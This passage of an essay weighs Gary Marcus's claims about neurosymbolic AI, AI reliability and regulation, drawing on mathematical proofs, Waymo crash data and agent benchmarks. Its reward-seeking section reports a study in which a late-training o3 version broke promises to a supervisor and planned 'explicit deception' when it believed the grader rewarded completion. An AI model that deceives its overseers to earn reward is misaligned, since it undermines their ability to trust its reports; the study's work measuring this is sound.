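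| Result | What the neural network did | What symbolic tools did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, July 2024 | Suggested proof steps | Lean checked the steps, in training and during the search |
| AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Suggested extra points and lines to draw | A deduction engine worked out what followed |
| Google and OpenAI models, July 2025 | Wrote complete proofs in English | No proof checker took part in the exam |
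| OpenAI's manuscripts, October 2026 | Found the arguments and wrote the papers | Lean checked fewer than half; OpenAI did not disclose any earlier role |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Developed the proof with a mathematician and wrote the code | Mathlib supplied known results, and Lean checked everything |

In 2024, two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. That was one point short of a gold medal. Both programs were hybrids, and neither half could have done the job alone. For example, if AlphaGeometry has to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, its symbolic deduction engine gets stuck until its neural network adds the midpoint of the third side. The engine then finds two matching triangles and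 finishes the proof. At the Olympiad, people had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35, enough for gold, within the students' time limit. Both read the problems and answered them in English. Among systems that used Lean, Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold and ByteDance's Seed Prover silver on the same exam, according to the timeline on Lean's website. Lean was still useful, but a network could now reach gold without it, which is the clearest result against the idea that advanced reasoning needs a symbolic engine. Marcus can reply that the companies said little about training, where symbolic checkers may have helped sort good answers from bad.

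The same uncertainty applies to the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 open problems and produced solutions or partial results for 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 63% fully solved, and estimates that each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026). Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. The rest had no Lean proof, so a result did not need a formal proof. Checking still mattered, since OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others.

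In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus asked whether the model had written each proof in one go and had Lean check it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. He was right to ask, because if Lean only checked finished proofs, the network made the discoveries by itself, but if Lean's corrections guided the model, the system was much closer to AlphaProof.

Lean's role is clearer in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can differ from the standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and then steered Claude toward another in which it might be possible to combine two ideas. He says that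 Claude came up with a key step near the end of the proof. On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper.

Other people checked the proof within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code compiles, proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and passes several independent checkers. One checker took about 28 minutes, according to the log in Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A written version would run to about 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first said 250,000, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke.) No referee could have checked that many pages by hand, so without Lean nobody would know that the proof was correct.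 Lean must have helped with the writing too, because getting 17 million lines to compile takes many rounds of error messages.

The Riemann proof is therefore the strongest mathematical evidence for hybrids, while the 2025 Olympiad is the strongest evidence against needing them. But the proof doesn't show that the network needed Lean to have the ideas. Earlier in 2026, Claude had found a smaller result while working on the same hypothesis. Anthropic said Claude then worked with an employee to put it into Lean while two mathematicians examined the findings.

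### How Marcus reads the record

Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In his 2025 essay he argued that simply making networks bigger had stopped producing much improvement, and that the real gains came from giving them symbolic tools. His main example was the code interpreter, which lets a language model write a short Python program, run it and use the result. He noted that xAI's Grok 4 did much better on a hard general exam when it could use tools. He also compared two OpenAI systems on crossword grids. ChatGPT, apparently without code, produced a grid with "RCRCT" as one of the words, while o3 built correct grids by writing a program.

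Marcus has been even more enthusiastic about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits programs. In a post on X, he called it the most neurosymbolic thing he had ever seen, counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and said it was "categorically" not a victory for pure language models. When someone asked why he treated the labs' use of such tools as a failure, he said he didn't.

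Critics reply that this is not what Marcus asked for. One commenter, in a forum thread called *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, summed up his argument as "Python is symbolic, so I was right all along!" and called it a surrender. The comment is unfair in one respect, because Marcus already counted AlphaGo and the Rubik's Cube hand as hybrids in 2019 and so did not loosen his definition afterward. If Hinton's remark about putting programs inside covered tools like these, Hinton was wrong.

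But the critics have the stronger case on the larger question. In 2019 Marcus wanted systems with built-in knowledge of objects and people that closely combined neural networks and symbols. With a code interpreter, the network determines when a program is needed, writes it, and interprets the output. Marcus says that companies built this ability in, but they built only the connection to Python, and the network learned to write programs from examples. A code interpreter makes a network more accurate, as a calculator does an accountant, but it explains little about how the network itself works. Marcus partly concedes this in the same essay, where he writes that general intelligence will need far more integration than "a mere bolt-on".

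The evidence for deeper integration comes from smaller experiments. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a system in which a network recognizes colored objects and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged. Mao told Scientific American that a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many and still reached 92% with a hundredth as many. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a 2026 Tufts University study of robots solving a version of the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best neural model. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not trained on, it succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. But as Marcus acknowledges, its designers built it for this kind of task. Sutton would expect hand-built structure to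 win at first under these conditions.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closer to what Marcus had wanted. It scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and 99% with different supporting software. The test's organizers said that it kept compact symbolic notes on each game, recording the positions of objects and what each control did. Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but warned that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked. The notes support the claim that good reasoning needs explicit world models, but if the network learned to write them by itself, they support Bengio's side of the 2019 debate at least as well.

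Marcus was more reserved about the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he called it "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that the mathematician guided the work and that it relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which led to little else. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), instead expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Both think checkable answers matter, but they disagree about how many problems have them. Deep Blue is a poor comparison because it could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about medicine.

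### What would change the argument

Marcus's claim would be much harder to defend if a network that had no code interpreter, search program or proof checker, either in training or in use, matched the best tool-using systems on long, exact tasks. The 2025 Olympiad models came close to showing this for short proofs, but confirming it would require their makers to disclose how they trained them. His weaker claim, that symbolic tools help, would fail only if removing the tools made no difference, which nobody expects.

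Sutton's claim would be hard to defend if hand-coded knowledge gave an advantage that lasted as computing power grew. To test this, researchers could repeat Mao's experiment or the Tufts one with much larger networks and much more data. Sutton predicts that the advantage would disappear, while Marcus should predict that some of it would remain. Bengio's position would be weaker if networks still needed an outside program to keep track of variables after several more design changes, and stronger if OpenAI showed that Astra's note-taking came from training alone.

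## Are today's systems reliable enough to trust?

Marcus and Davis described a robustness gap between working some of the time and working dependably. This gap matters more when failures do more harm. Marcus said on The Jim Rutt Show that a bad book recommendation wastes a little money, but a driverless car that had an accident one time in ten would be a disaster.

Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. A system that is right 99.9% of the time does so about 90% of the time, but its success rate also falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps.

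The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An early misunderstanding can ruin everything after it, but a system that checks its own work can recover. If a system gets 99% of steps right and then catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, it does as well as one that gets 99.9% right.

### Driverless cars

In 2019 Marcus said the best driverless cars needed human help about once in 10,000 miles. Rutt looked up the American traffic death rate during the interview and found 1.25 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one every 80 million miles. Marcus concluded the cars were many orders of magnitude less reliable than people.

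This compares interventions with deaths. An intervention means that a person took over, perhaps only as a precaution, and many interventions would not have ended in a crash. Even crashes are far more common than deaths. According to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles Americans drove in 2022, counting only crashes reported to police. That is about 260 crashed vehicles for every death at Rutt's rate. So Marcus's figure showed that the cars weren't ready to drive alone, but it didn't measure how many people they would have killed.

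Marcus also said that a million accident-free miles would be far too few to show that a car was as safe as a person. He was right about deaths. If a car kills people at a rate r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). At the human rate, a car has a 99% chance of driving a million miles without killing anyone, so nearly any car would pass. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is lower, it must drive far enough without a death that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That requires rn to be about 3, or 240 million miles. A million miles is more informative about accidents in general, since a car that averages 3.3 crashes per million miles has only about a 4% chance of driving that far without one.

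On 24 September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no human driver, through the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. A more detailed breakdown from Waymo covers the 220.6 million miles through March:

| Crashes per million miles | Driverless cars | Human drivers | Difference |
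|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |

The first row comes from only about three crashes, but human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance, so luck is a very poor explanation. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human figures for where in each city its cars drive. The human figures include people in old cars, but in a study of insurance claims led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, the driverless cars still had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that outside researchers found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

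None of this proves that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate. They have driven more than 240 million miles, but that would be enough only if nobody had died. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. A death counts even if the driverless car did nothing wrong. One death raises the requirement to about 380 million miles, and two raise it to about 500 million. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to get a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

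The cars also work under easier conditions than Marcus had in mind. In *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix, 2022), an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, he said that driverless cars might work in Arizona, in good weather, on well-mapped roads. He doubted that more data would get them to work everywhere. He gave the example of a Tesla that would have hit a man carrying a stop sign if the person in the car had not been paying attention. He attributed the error to the car's training data, which included pictures of people and pictures of stop signs, but not pictures of people carrying stop signs.

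His narrow case has proved much bigger than he suggested. San Francisco and Los Angeles now have more driverless miles between them than Phoenix. But analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The safety comparison leaves out freeways, the cities in it get little snow, and staff at a remote center can advise the cars. Within those limits, the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, so they have closed the robustness gap by the most important measure. They still can't take a passenger anywhere in any weather, which is what Marcus meant by full autonomy.

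### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Household robots were much further behind in 2019. Marcus said that the best-selling one was still the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which doesn't handle objects. He and Rutt agreed that no robot was close to passing Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar American kitchen and makes a cup of coffee.

Marcus illustrated the difficulty with a battery-powered fan he wanted to put away. A robot would have to find the fan, choose a good place to grip its long stalk, and recognize that the base was only a holder and would drop off when the robot lifted the fan. He said his housekeeper and his five-year-old could both do this easily. Laboratory robots did impressive things, but usually with good lighting and known objects.

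By late 2025 robots could do parts of the coffee test. In April of that year the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made mistakes. In November a robot running one of the company's later models made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Wozniak's test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, which neither demonstration showed. That autumn another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, with deliveries planned for 2026. A company employee could operate it remotely for chores it couldn't do on its own.

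Remote control makes it hard to assess robots' progress, because the operator supplies the judgment that Marcus said robots lacked. A video of one success is also weak evidence. A convincing test would send a robot with no operator to hundreds of unfamiliar kitchens and count how often it made a cup of coffee.

### Office work and facts

Software agents, models that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task, have improved quickly on paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals, mostly freelancers, had completed. The projects include video games, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

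An agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it meets the instructions at least as well as the professional's does. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

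The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Scores on long jobs can rise this fast partly because small improvements at each step compound. If every project consisted of 100 independent steps, an agent would score 2.5% by getting each step right 96.4% of the time, and 41.3% by getting each step right 99.1% of the time. The error rate per step would have fallen by a factor of about four. For an agent to finish 90% of projects, it would have to fall by another factor of eight.

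An agent whose work is good enough 41.3% of the time is useful mainly to clients who can tell good work from bad. The test sets a somewhat high standard, because it compares agents with work that a professional had already completed successfully rather than with what a randomly chosen freelancer would have sent. But it also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, which is a large part of many jobs.

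Chatbots can also get simple facts wrong, and Marcus has long complained about fluent systems that state falsehoods. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), he said he had predicted such errors in a 2001 book and gave the example of a chatbot that falsely claimed he had a pet chicken named Henrietta.

Such errors are more serious when people act on the answers. If a chatbot gets 14% of questions about voting logistics wrong, a voter who asks it five unrelated questions has less than an even chance of getting five correct answers. Even a model that can prove hard theorems could make such mistakes. A computer can check a proof, but a voter may find out that a deadline was wrong only after missing it. Election rules also change, so a model can reason correctly from old information and still mislead people.

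### The book's recipe for trust

In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis propose making machines trustworthy by giving them common sense and a deep understanding of the world, and by building them with sound engineering practices such as safety margins and backup systems. Skeptic's podcast page, *Gary Marcus — Rebooting AI*, describes the goal as AI that we can trust "in our homes, our cars, and our doctors' offices".

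The book presents superintelligence as little cause for concern. Marcus told Rutt that its message was not to worry about killer robots, at least anytime soon. As in 2014, he pointed out that machines had shown no interest in harming people, and he added that anyone they did attack could lock the door or climb a tree. He was more worried about people misusing AI. He guessed that artificial general intelligence was 20 to 100 years away, and probably closer to 50.

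Understanding prevents one kind of disaster. A machine with common sense would know that someone who asks it to make paper clips doesn't want it to melt down the family car for the metal. But a machine could know what people want and still not do it, just as a con artist understands his victims and cheats them anyway.

The best recent evidence on this question comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

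Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, without any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. For the other, the roles were reversed. If the researchers had put these claims in the prompt instead, a capable model might have recognized the test and behaved accordingly.

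Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it would fail the task if it kept the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when it came to believe the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the model recalled that the leaders wanted honesty, wrote that its plan was "explicit deception", and went ahead with it.

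The honesty test extended the study's main measurement, which used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. In that measurement too, the grader's influence grew during training, while results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed much less. The researchers separately examined whether later versions were simply better at absorbing documents and found that this did not adequately explain the change. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports to regulators, showed the same pattern as the first.

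The study covers only one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and versions of o3 without the safety training that a public model gets. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training could have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the study shows a serious gap in the recipe. The late version understood what a promise was and what the leaders wanted, and more understanding would not have made it keep its word. Understanding can also make the problem harder to find, because a model that knows what its graders want will do well on tests of honesty.

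The engineering part of the recipe is more convincing. Engineers could stress-test a model before release by training it to believe something false and watching what it does. The study also weakens the argument that robots have never shown any interest in attacking us. The late version deceived its supervisor without any interest in doing harm, because training had rewarded finishing the job.

### Marcus on risk and regulation

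Since 2019 Marcus has become much more worried about AI, though mostly not about superintelligence. In his 2022 interview with Hendrix he said misinformation worried him most, because GPT-3 was very good at producing it and bad at detecting it. A troll farm could use it to write a hundred versions of one false story, which would be harder for automatic filters to catch than a hundred copies. He called that period the worst moment of AI, because people were giving power to tools they could not control. He had expressed a similar worry in 2014 about how much faulty programs control.

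ChatGPT's success that November changed Marcus's view of the companies. He told Hendrix that they had dropped their commitment to responsible AI once they saw how much money they might make. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within about a day, after it began repeating Nazi slogans. In 2023, when its Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, Microsoft patched the chatbot and kept it running.

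In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped. In May he testified to a Senate subcommittee beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He proposed a safety review before companies release AI widely, like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could monitor products afterward and recall them. He also asked for money for research into safer kinds of AI.

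Marcus had told people not to worry about killer robots, but he later signed a letter that warned about losing control of civilization. He explained in an essay that same month that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems, and that an unreliable system with a large audience and access to the internet is enough.

*Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) turned this into political demands for privacy, disclosure of training data, legal liability and independent oversight. Marcus compared AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in the water and leave society to clean up. The harms he had in mind included fake nude pictures of teenage girls, biased hiring software and the use of artists' work without payment. He told Hendrix that an AI takeover was not impossible but not a pressing concern, and that companies talked about it partly to distract from the harm they were already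 doing. In 2025 he opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

Marcus may be right about some companies' motives, but those motives don't affect whether the danger is real. The reward-seeking study found deliberate deception in a model far from superintelligent, which makes it harder to put off dealing with the danger. The two concerns also compete less than he suggests, since the safety review he proposed to the Senate could test a model for both biased hiring decisions and broken promises.

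Driverless cars are the best argument for Marcus's proposals. Federal rules require operators to report every crash in which someone claims an injury or an airbag goes off, so outsiders can check Waymo's figures. A similar rule for chatbots would let outsiders count the serious mistakes that companies know about.
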